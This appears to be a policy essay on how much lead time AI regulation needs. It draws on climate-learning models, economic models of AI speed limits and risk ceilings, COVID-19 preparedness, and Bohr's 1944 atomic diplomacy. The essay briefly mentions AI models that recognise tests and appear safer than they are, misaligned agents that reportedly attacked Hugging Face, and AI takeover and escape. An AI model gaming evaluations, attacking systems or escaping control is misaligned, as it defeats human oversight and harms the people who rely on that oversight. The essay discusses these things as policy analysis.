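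A government may not need to know climate sensitivity precisely, however. In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) modeled a government that updates its beliefs each year from new temperature data. It needed 50 to 100 years to learn climate sensitivity to within 5%, consistent with an earlier estimate of about 90 years for a related quantity, the heat capacity of the oceans. But it could rule out extremely high values after about 17 years on average, and those values are most of the reason to cut emissions early as insurance. Compared with a case in which the government already knew climate sensitivity, uncertainty lowered the best current level of emissions by 38% without learning, but by only 19% with it.

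This is a good argument for a smaller hedge, but half of the insurance remained. Kelly and Tan also found that learning was slower if climate sensitivity was high, and their average of 17 years gives that case little weight because they considered it unlikely. A government would therefore be reassured fairly quickly if the danger were small, but would wait longer for a clear answer if it were large. AI evaluators may not get even the quick reassurance, since a model that recognizes a test can appear safer than it is.

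### An argument addressed to climate skeptics

Governments can also speed up learning through their actions. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) used this to argue that even climate skeptics, whom they defined as people unsure whether humans or natural causes are warming the planet, should want to cut emissions.

In their model, the temperature change over a period is

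Δτ = α + βc + ε

where c is emissions, α is warming from natural causes, β is the effect of each unit of emissions, and ε is random variation of at most e in either direction. Either emissions cause the trend and α is zero, or nature causes it and β is zero. At one level of emissions, c = α/β, both theories predict the same warming and nobody can tell them apart. The further emissions move from that level, the better the chance of finding out. Within the range where some doubt remains, the probability of learning the truth in one period is

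|α − βc|/2e

using the value of α from the natural theory and the value of β from the human one.

Suppose both theories predict 0.2°C of warming per decade at the current emissions of 10 units, and random variation is at most 0.1°C. If the world cuts emissions to 5 units, the human theory predicts 0.1°C and the natural theory still predicts 0.2°C. One decade of data would then have a 50% chance of settling the question. Raising emissions to 15 units would be equally informative, but a skeptic who wants to learn should prefer the cut, because the world could resume emitting if the gas turned out to be harmless but could not take back the extra gas if it turned out to be harmful.

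Van Wijnbergen and Willems estimate that a change in emissions takes about ten years to have a noticeable effect on temperature. They cite acid rain as a precedent. In the 1960s people disputed whether pollution was making Norway's lakes and streams acidic. Governments cut sulfur emissions anyway, and the acidity fell after several years, which left little doubt that pollution was the cause. In their model, the motive to learn whether people cause warming can be so strong that a skeptic might want lower emissions than someone who is already convinced.

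A skeptic could reasonably reply that there are cheaper ways to find out. In the model, people learn only by watching how temperature responds to emissions, but scientists had other evidence. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which fits warming by greenhouse gases but not by a brighter sun. An experiment on this scale would also need many governments to cooperate, and some would refuse.

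The argument does not transfer easily to a pause in AI development. Cutting emissions reveals what emissions do, but a pause may reveal little about what unbuilt systems could do. Ha-Duong cites Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann's point that if people can discover the consequences of an irreversible development only by undertaking it, the case for some development becomes stronger. The climate argument applies better to the way companies release models. A company can offer a model to a small group of users first, learn from their experience and widen access later, but it cannot reverse an open-weight release.

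## Economic models of when to slow or regulate AI

AI researchers learn much of what they know by building a system and letting people use it, so the most informative step may be irreversible. Climate scientists, by contrast, can study warming through ice cores and satellites without causing more of it.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow AI down now but thinks doing so made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using a pause to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

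### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists have reached nearly opposite advice on AI by making different assumptions about how society learns about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, regardless of how much it uses the technology. Under that assumption, society should adopt the technology slowly at first, to limit its exposure if the technology proves dangerous. If the damage would be proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

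Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn about a technology's harms only by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe this "active" learning as his main addition to Acemoglu and Lensman's approach. Because learning requires use, slow adoption delays the discovery of harm. Gans finds that this generally favors faster adoption, especially if society can reverse the adoption later.

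Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it would be worth $100 billion a year with everyone using it. If it is dangerous, a year of full use would do $2 trillion of damage. Releasing it to everyone therefore has an expected loss of $110 billion in the first year. A trial with a tenth of the users has an expected loss of only $11 billion, and it shows whether the system is safe. Releasing the system to everyone only if it proves safe then has an expected value of $90 billion a year. The trial is well worth its cost if waiting would reveal nothing, but if a year of waiting would also show whether the system is safe, waiting is better because it avoids the $11 billion loss.

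Gans's conclusion assumes that damage is proportional to use. If even a small trial could cause the full $2 trillion in damage, its expected loss would be $191 billion, and if the harm were permanent, stopping the trial would not help. The conclusion therefore applies much better to biased hiring software than to loss of control.

### A speed limit that moves

People probably learn about most technologies both by doing and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. A technology is either good or bad for society. At each date t, an AI company chooses the technology's level ℓ, which can represent the scale of the company's AI models or how widely people use them. The company can raise the level or keep it the same but never lower it. People learn more when the level rises (learning by doing) and as time passes at a given level (learning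 by waiting). The two can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has been at a high level for years.

The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it captures more than its share of the gains or suffers less than its share of the harm. If society's payoff is v, the company's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function.

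The recommended rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in control. That path becomes a cap, and the company may do as it likes within it. The regulator raises the cap when the news is good and leaves it unchanged when the news is bad.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this rule robust because it makes society's worst outcome, across all combinations of what the company might learn and want, as good as possible. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no policy can beat direct control by the regulator, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit guarantees at least as good a result. A company that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. If it stays below the cap, it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping, and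 society, which is more cautious than the company, also gains from the restraint.

A tax on scale gives no such guarantee. In the 2024 paper, which covers only learning by doing, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a steady tax can let a company continue until disaster strikes, because each uneventful step makes it slightly more optimistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After five years without a visible disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls only to 13%.

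If there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is also the only robust policy that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway. A company therefore gains nothing by trying to get better terms later. An extension of the model allows a bad technology to become good as researchers find safeguards and governments build institutions, with this change happening more slowly at higher levels of technology. Waiting then provides information and also gives protections time to develop, and an adjusted speed limit is still the best robust policy.

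This kind of robustness protects against the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not against errors in the estimate of danger it uses to set the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of extreme AI risk differed about a hundredfold. Depending on its estimate, a regulator might set a cap that stops development today or one that no company ever reaches. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level and enforce the cap, which requires staff and legal powers that governments are still acquiring.

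Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 pause letter looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Their earlier warning about optimism that grows in the absence of disasters is a reason not to rely heavily on the point about harm.

### Seventeen months of research

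In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates a minimum time for one kind of preparation, safety research. The regulator in his model wants to ensure that the monthly danger from AI never exceeds a ceiling and that no new capability arrives more than a year late, since a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. The calculation covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

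The danger is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan expresses it as a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h, is the hazard of operating the model, and k is the hazard of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard. The lead-time calculation has four steps.

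1. With no safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means an expected wait of about eleven days before catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Researchers therefore have to cut the hazard about 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. If companies devote all their computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
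3. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

The 17.2 months are a minimum for L, and the 30 months correspond to W if the government acts as soon as AI can automate software engineering. L appears to be well below W, but this result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

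| Productivity of safety research (Gan's central value = 1) | Minimum research time | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Yes, barely |
| 0.6 | 28.6 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | No |

Below 0.57, the research cannot fit into 30 months under any policy. A company also needs some computing power to develop AI, so Gan can show a workable schedule only from 0.69 upward. In that schedule, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

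At a productivity of 0.69, this schedule leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's main scenario. But customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least 1, seven and a half months of research at the start would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Better evidence on how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce the loss.

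#### Where the numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are judgments taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The nonprofit supposed that full-speed development would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that mandatory risk assessments could reduce that chance to around 40%. It gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan derived the 2.9 months from the two percentages by assuming that the assessments would do as much good as a particular kind of twelve-month pause.

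Gan also tried full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, but he lowered the ceiling in proportion, so the minimum research time did not change. A skeptic might keep the ceiling fixed instead. With everything else the same, a full-speed risk of 25% would then require only a twelvefold cut in the hazard, and the minimum would fall to about ten and a half months. At 5%, it would be just over three months. Much of the 17.2 months therefore comes from the full-speed risk assumed in the AI Futures Project's example.

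The ceiling also permits a high total risk, since the chance of catastrophe would reach 77% if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. The chance is much lower under Gan's schedules because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

Research done in advance would shorten the wait. On Gan's figures, one extra halving beforehand would reduce the minimum to 14.2 months, and the promises could be kept unless productivity fell below about 0.47. But this works only if lessons from weaker models also apply to stronger ones. Gan tested a case in which half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end and stronger models make safety research three times as productive. In that case, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the first day to the tenth month. However, waiting that long gains only about three percentage points of safety, and by then the danger may already exceed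 a strict ceiling.

In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A regulator who slows AI therefore needs some reason to think the extra time will produce working safeguards.

### Amodei's case and the price of delay

Amodei believes today's models provide such a reason, calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He called for slower progress in September 2026 because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars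 of damage.

Amodei's plan has three parts: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress across democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gan cites Amodei's optimism about safety research and observes that it is "not a number a regulator can rely on." Amodei has a commercial interest in the rules for his industry, although his plan would restrain his own company too.

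Delay would lead to many deaths if AI is as beneficial as he expects. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI could save half of them, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, or roughly 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's 75% estimate could easily accept the delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should reject it, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

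Some safety research need not delay AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period, and safety research gets most of its extra computing power early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. Much of the risk remains, but the developer does not fall behind its rivals.

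The other main objection to delay is that it would lose ground to rivals, which Leavy (2026) raised against Amodei the same month in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power is the more important advantage. The United States leads in it by nine to one, so he argues that slowing down may reduce its overall speed little or not at all. He considers several ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power or American export controls breaking down.

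Gan's calculation depends a good deal on the size of the lead. If rivals left room for only three months of delay, 21 months would be available, and safety research would have to be at least 0.82 times as productive as he assumes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions whether it needs a particular lead. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and says Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it.

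Gan's figure of 17.2 months also excludes the time needed to set up the ceiling. The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best of its four proposals, but says it needs more preparation than the others because outside assessors would have to quantify each company's risk. The METR assessment it cites as an existing example does not quantify that risk.

### How AI differs from climate change

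AI changes much faster than the climate or scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, but now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A five-year lead time, which is short for climate policy, is therefore very long for AI.

Climate damage builds up gradually, so a government that starts five years late faces a somewhat warmer world and can still limit further warming. Mistakes with AI tend to be either easier or much harder to correct. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it may never regain control of a system that has escaped.

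Scientists also agree much more about how warming works than about how advanced AI would behave. They have known since the nineteenth century that CO2 traps heat, and have mainly disputed how much warming it causes. AI researchers still disagree about whether a highly capable system would try to take control. Gan had no established theory from which to derive his hazard function, and chose its shape to fit an example.

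Climate scientists have more than 150 years of thermometer readings, and ice cores that go back hundreds of thousands of years. The record of capable AI agents covers only a few years, and companies hold most of it. But a researcher can copy an AI model, change one thing and run it thousands of times, while nobody can rerun the twentieth century with lower emissions. With enough access to company models, governments could learn about existing AI systems much faster than climate scientists learned about CO2. They would still have to judge how far those lessons apply to stronger systems that nobody has built.

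## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19

Virologists have had some success in preparing for a virus that did not yet exist by studying its relatives. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already knew how to design a vaccine against it because they had spent years working on a related coronavirus. The vaccine research supports the often-made claim that COVID-19 proves early preparation works, but other preparations went much worse. Governments neglected years of warnings, and much of what they had prepared was for influenza.

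### A vaccine design made in advance

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) is a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. It kills about a third of known patients but spreads poorly between people. Barney Graham, Kizzmekia Corbett and their colleagues at the NIH used the MERS virus as a prototype pathogen, a member of a virus family that researchers study closely in the hope that their findings will apply to an unknown relative.

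The researchers concentrated on the spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape as it fuses with a cell. The antibodies that block infection best tend to bind to its earlier shape, but the spike is unstable and easily shifts into the later one. The researchers and their university partners found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiffer amino acid, held it in the earlier shape. In mice, the stabilized MERS spike produced a stronger immune response than the natural one. The same change also stabilized the spikes of the SARS virus and of a coronavirus that causes colds, so there was good reason to expect it to work on the next coronavirus to emerge.

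They also needed a quick way to make the vaccine. Preparing cells to produce a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year, but factories can make messenger RNA (mRNA) in weeks, and the body's own cells then use it to build the protein. The NIH and the company Moderna had already shown that mRNA for the stabilized MERS spike protected mice from a lethal infection.

| Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence | Step |
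|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Scientists release the new virus's genetic sequence |
| 11 January | 1 | Researchers have added the two prolines to its spike, without new experiments |
| 15 January | 5 | Manufacture of the vaccine has begun |
| 16 March | 66 | First human trial begins |
| 29 May | 140 | Second-stage trial begins |
| 18 December | 343 | US regulators authorize Moderna's vaccine |

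Human trials and the regulators' review took 277 of the 343 days. Nobody could have tested a vaccine for this virus on people before the virus appeared. The early research had removed most of the design work, leaving the steps that could not be done in advance.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, estimated what the American government had paid for this head start. From 121 patents and histories of the field, they listed 205 scientists connected with the key inventions, then traced the scientists' papers to 2,676 NIH grants. A grant counted as directly related if one of those scientists led it and it concerned one of four inventions:

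- the fatty particles that carry the mRNA
- the chemical changes that keep the immune system from attacking it
- the stabilized spike
- the methods for turning mRNA into a vaccine

Only 34 grants qualified. Together with military and emergency-preparedness contracts, they made up the $337 million in public spending before the pandemic, about 1% of the $31.9 billion the government had spent by March 2022. The government used 92% of the $31.9 billion to buy doses.

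Vaccines against COVID-19 prevented an estimated 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, which would make $337 million a very low price, but Lalani and colleagues call that figure a likely underestimate. It omits spending by private companies and other governments, as well as $5.9 billion in indirectly related NIH grants. They also started from vaccines that had succeeded and worked backward. A government in 1995 could not have known which 34 grants would matter, and would have had to pay for many others that led nowhere. They cite another study that put NIH spending on all vaccine technologies before 2020 at $17.2 billion, which is closer to the price of a program when nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed. Most of the money they counted was not for coronaviruses. The largest item, $148 million, went to Moderna in 2016 for a vaccine against Zika, an epidemic that faded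 before any vaccine was ready.

Rival vaccines give a rough idea of what would have happened without the early research grants, which a tally of the grants can't show. AstraZeneca's vaccine used a spike protein without the two stabilizing prolines, and Britain authorized it on 30 December 2020, only four weeks after Pfizer and BioNTech's mRNA vaccine. Chinese companies had vaccines made from killed virus, a much older method, at about the same time. Both types were generally less effective than the mRNA vaccines. CureVac's mRNA vaccine had the stabilized spike but not the chemically modified mRNA. It was only 48% effective in its main trial, against about 95% for Pfizer's and Moderna's, although CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants. The early research may therefore have improved the vaccines more than it sped them up, though that improvement was still very valuable.

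The United States has since given up part of this head start, so lead time can evidently grow again after people have paid to shorten it. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services canceled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other methods. mRNA vaccines' protection against infection does fade within months, but they protect much better against severe illness and death. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation that finances vaccines, offered Moderna up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the bird flu vaccine.

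### Warnings and exercises

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. It complained that governments spent heavily during each outbreak and then lost interest, leaving many recommendations from earlier reviews unimplemented.

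In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned that the world was unprepared for a fast-moving pandemic. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of COVID-19 cases about three months later, too soon for anyone to have built much in response. But the board was repeating an old warning. In 2017 the WHO had listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet known.

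Britain's neglect of such warnings is unusually well documented because a public inquiry obtained the papers and questioned the ministers. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published her first findings in July 2024 in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). The report describes how more than 950 officials and emergency planners spent three days in October 2016 on Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. They concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 lessons.

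Ministers set up a board to act on the results by early 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began, 14 of the 22 lessons had not been fully implemented. Hallett rejects Brexit as the full explanation, since the work would have missed its deadline anyway.

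Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, came closer to what happened with COVID-19. Officials imagined a MERS outbreak in England with 50 cases and 650 possible contacts, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own outbreak in 2015. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never produced the paper on South Korea.

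After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in 2015, South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. Taiwan had made similar preparations after SARS. In the terms of the lead-time argument, South Korea had nearly five years of warning, starting in 2015, while Britain had a few weeks in early 2020. Both governments had access to the scientific evidence, but officials seem to have needed a frightening outbreak at home to persuade them, and to have found simulations and outbreaks abroad much less convincing.

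A mild outbreak at home can instead make governments complacent. Hallett finds that the 2009 influenza pandemic, which caused only slight illness in most people, gave British governments a false sense of security. It is therefore hard to say how much the AI incidents of 2026 will help, since legislators could later remember them as proof that the problem was manageable.

Some of the work that followed Cygnus was useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, and in March 2020 they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week. One minister told the inquiry that Brexit planning also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could move to the pandemic response. Britain also had some research projects "in hibernation", which scientists had planned in advance and could start as soon as an outbreak began.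 But it committed only about £3.8 million to them from 2009 to January 2020, while Hallett cites an estimate that COVID-19 led to more than £376 billion in government spending.

Delays of days mattered once the virus was spreading. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report cited modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48% of them. The exact number depends on the model, but when infections double every few days, the time a government spends devising its response during the emergency will lead to many more deaths.

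### Preparing for influenza

Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only national pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza, and officials assumed that a country ready for flu would be ready for any pandemic. Influenza was a sensible guess because it had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

But the strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it dealt mainly with how to cope with the sick and the dead. Its worst-case assumptions implied up to 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population. A separate program for rare and deadly infections such as Ebola and MERS traced contacts and isolated patients, but only in small numbers, and its new treatment centers for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Britain had no plan for using these methods on a pandemic scale, which COVID-19 required.

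Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that giving up on containment was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but his argument has merit. Laboratories able to test hundreds of thousands of people would have been useful against either influenza or COVID-19, although contact tracing works less well against influenza because it spreads faster from person to person. If he is right, a plan that depended less on which virus arrived would have helped Britain more than a better prediction of the virus.

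Williams, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* that the United States had stockpiled enough vaccine against the H5N1 strain of bird flu for hundreds of millions of doses, but it did not work against a coronavirus. Flu vaccine research did help, because some COVID-19 vaccines used production methods and immune-boosting ingredients developed for flu. Williams and colleagues work for Pfizer, which profits from spending on vaccines, but their example fits Toby Ord's advice to build resources with many uses before committing to a specific threat. An AI testing institute with skilled staff is such a resource, while a rule written for one model design is more like the stockpile, because it may not apply to other designs.

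#### The country that came first

In October 2019, two months before the outbreak in Wuhan, the first Global Health Security Index gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to handle epidemics. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. The table compares five countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, in rounded figures.

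| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 2,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 2,500 |
| Thailand | 6 | 73.2 | 300 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 110 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 10 |

Thailand and South Korea were the only non-Western countries in the top category for preparedness, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020). Both handled COVID-19 far better than the two highest-ranked countries did. So did New Zealand, which had a much lower score but could close its borders easily.

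The Index mostly measured what countries had on paper. GHS Index's *United States* shows full marks for laboratory systems and response planning, but zero for exercising the plans. In February 2020, the first test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent to state laboratories were faulty, and the country lost several weeks. The Index also could not measure whether leaders would use what they had. Its makers had never claimed that the top scorers were safe. At its launch, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019).

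A comparison of five countries chosen in hindsight cannot show that preparation is useless. Richer countries tend to count deaths more completely and to have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Global Health Security Index, adjusted for age and undercounted deaths. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower excess mortality, though the United States was a conspicuous exception.

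### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In 1976 the United States prepared quickly and on a large scale for a pandemic that never came. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza strain that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate the whole country.

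Clinics gave the first injections on 1 October and vaccinated about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. By then doctors had found no outbreak beyond Fort Dix, but they had begun to see cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis, among the vaccinated. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about 450, and around 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. The CDC's director, David Sencer, lost his job, and the government paid compensation for years.

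The bad outcome does not prove that the decision to vaccinate was bad. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and that vaccination would prevent half the deaths. The campaign would then save 5,000 lives on average, far more than it killed. A larger problem, according to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's government review, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), was that officials never properly separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. The country could have produced and stored the vaccine, then waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone.

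Stockpiling the vaccine would have been the act-then-learn policy. Manufacture took months and had to begin early, but officials could have stored the doses harmlessly and delayed the injections, which could not be undone. By October they had also learned a good deal, because the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an epidemic of the new strain. Officials argued that influenza could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That was a serious argument about lead time, though it supported preparing the clinics more clearly than starting the injections. For AI, a law that creates powers for use only in an emergency resembles stockpiling, while a law that restricts every developer from the first day resembles mass vaccination.

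### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments preparing for a pandemic in 2019 could look back on four influenza pandemics in a century and two recent outbreaks of deadly coronaviruses. Past cases like these let planners estimate the danger in numbers. Williams and colleagues cite a chance of over 2% a year for another pandemic and economic losses of $13.8 trillion from COVID-19. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in a decade is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so the expected loss over the decade is about $2.5 trillion if the next pandemic is equally costly. Research costing $17.2 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.7%. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, and there is no comparable way to calculate the chance that people will lose control of one. Someone who thinks that chance is nearly zero can therefore support every measure that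 Britain failed to take against COVID-19 without contradicting themselves.

The same difference makes the British record more worrying for anyone who hopes good arguments will lead to early preparation for AI. Ministers believed in the danger of a pandemic. Theresa May, the prime minister, called influenza the greatest risk the country faced, and the government had rehearsed for it in detail. The government still put more urgent business ahead of the preparations, and three years after the 2017 decision, most of the work was unfinished. A government that doubts the danger exists will probably abandon the work even more readily.

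Some critics use COVID-19 to argue against heeding warnings about AI. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the American political writer Michael Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He regards AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defense. The essay's subtitle states that "rushed regulation is bad regulation", and Lind opposes both comprehensive new regulation and leaving the industry to regulate itself.

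Britain's first lockdown gives some support to that warning. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that it was an ad hoc measure, with no guidelines for when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve. But officials had to rush because they had not considered the question earlier, so the case supports planning ahead at least as strongly. It also suggests that Lind could be right about laws and still underestimate the problem. Britain already had extensive public health powers in 2020, but it was short of laboratories and contact tracers, which existing laws could not supply.

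CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* presents AI as the latest in a series of false alarms. It contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions with COVID-19's toll of 7 million in three years. That toll includes only reported deaths. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and many more people would have died without vaccines. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a danger look as if it was never real. The prediction was too high, but governments would have been better prepared if they had believed it than if they had dismissed it.

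The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes a different objection, that governments acting to prevent catastrophes can present their failures as necessities, and that their conduct during COVID-19 gives little reason to trust AI regulators to resist politics. The institute campaigns against pandemic restrictions, but people who disagree with it about those restrictions can still worry about officials judging their own emergency measures. The objection applies most to broad emergency powers over AI and very little to work like Graham and Corbett's on MERS, because that work restricted nobody.

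## Niels Bohr's attempt to secure atomic control before the bomb

In 1944, the year before the first atomic bomb exploded, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control of the weapon. Control would require Soviet agreement, and Bohr thought Stalin would be more likely to trust an offer made before the bomb was finished than one made afterward. Both leaders refused, and the United States did not make a detailed offer until 1946, after it had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

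### What Bohr knew

Bohr himself had not expected anyone to build a bomb during the war. In 1939 he had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is extremely hard to separate from the rest. As Aaserud explains in *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’*, this was why Bohr turned down a secret invitation in early 1943 to join the British atomic work. That autumn he escaped from German-occupied Denmark. When British officials briefed him in London, he concluded that a bomb might be only months away.

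The basic physics had changed little since 1939, but Bohr changed his mind because he learned how large the American effort was. This fits Yudkowsky's point that most people know less than the leading project does. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he wrote that physicists everywhere had known the principles before the war, but that nobody could be certain "whether the task would surpass human resources".

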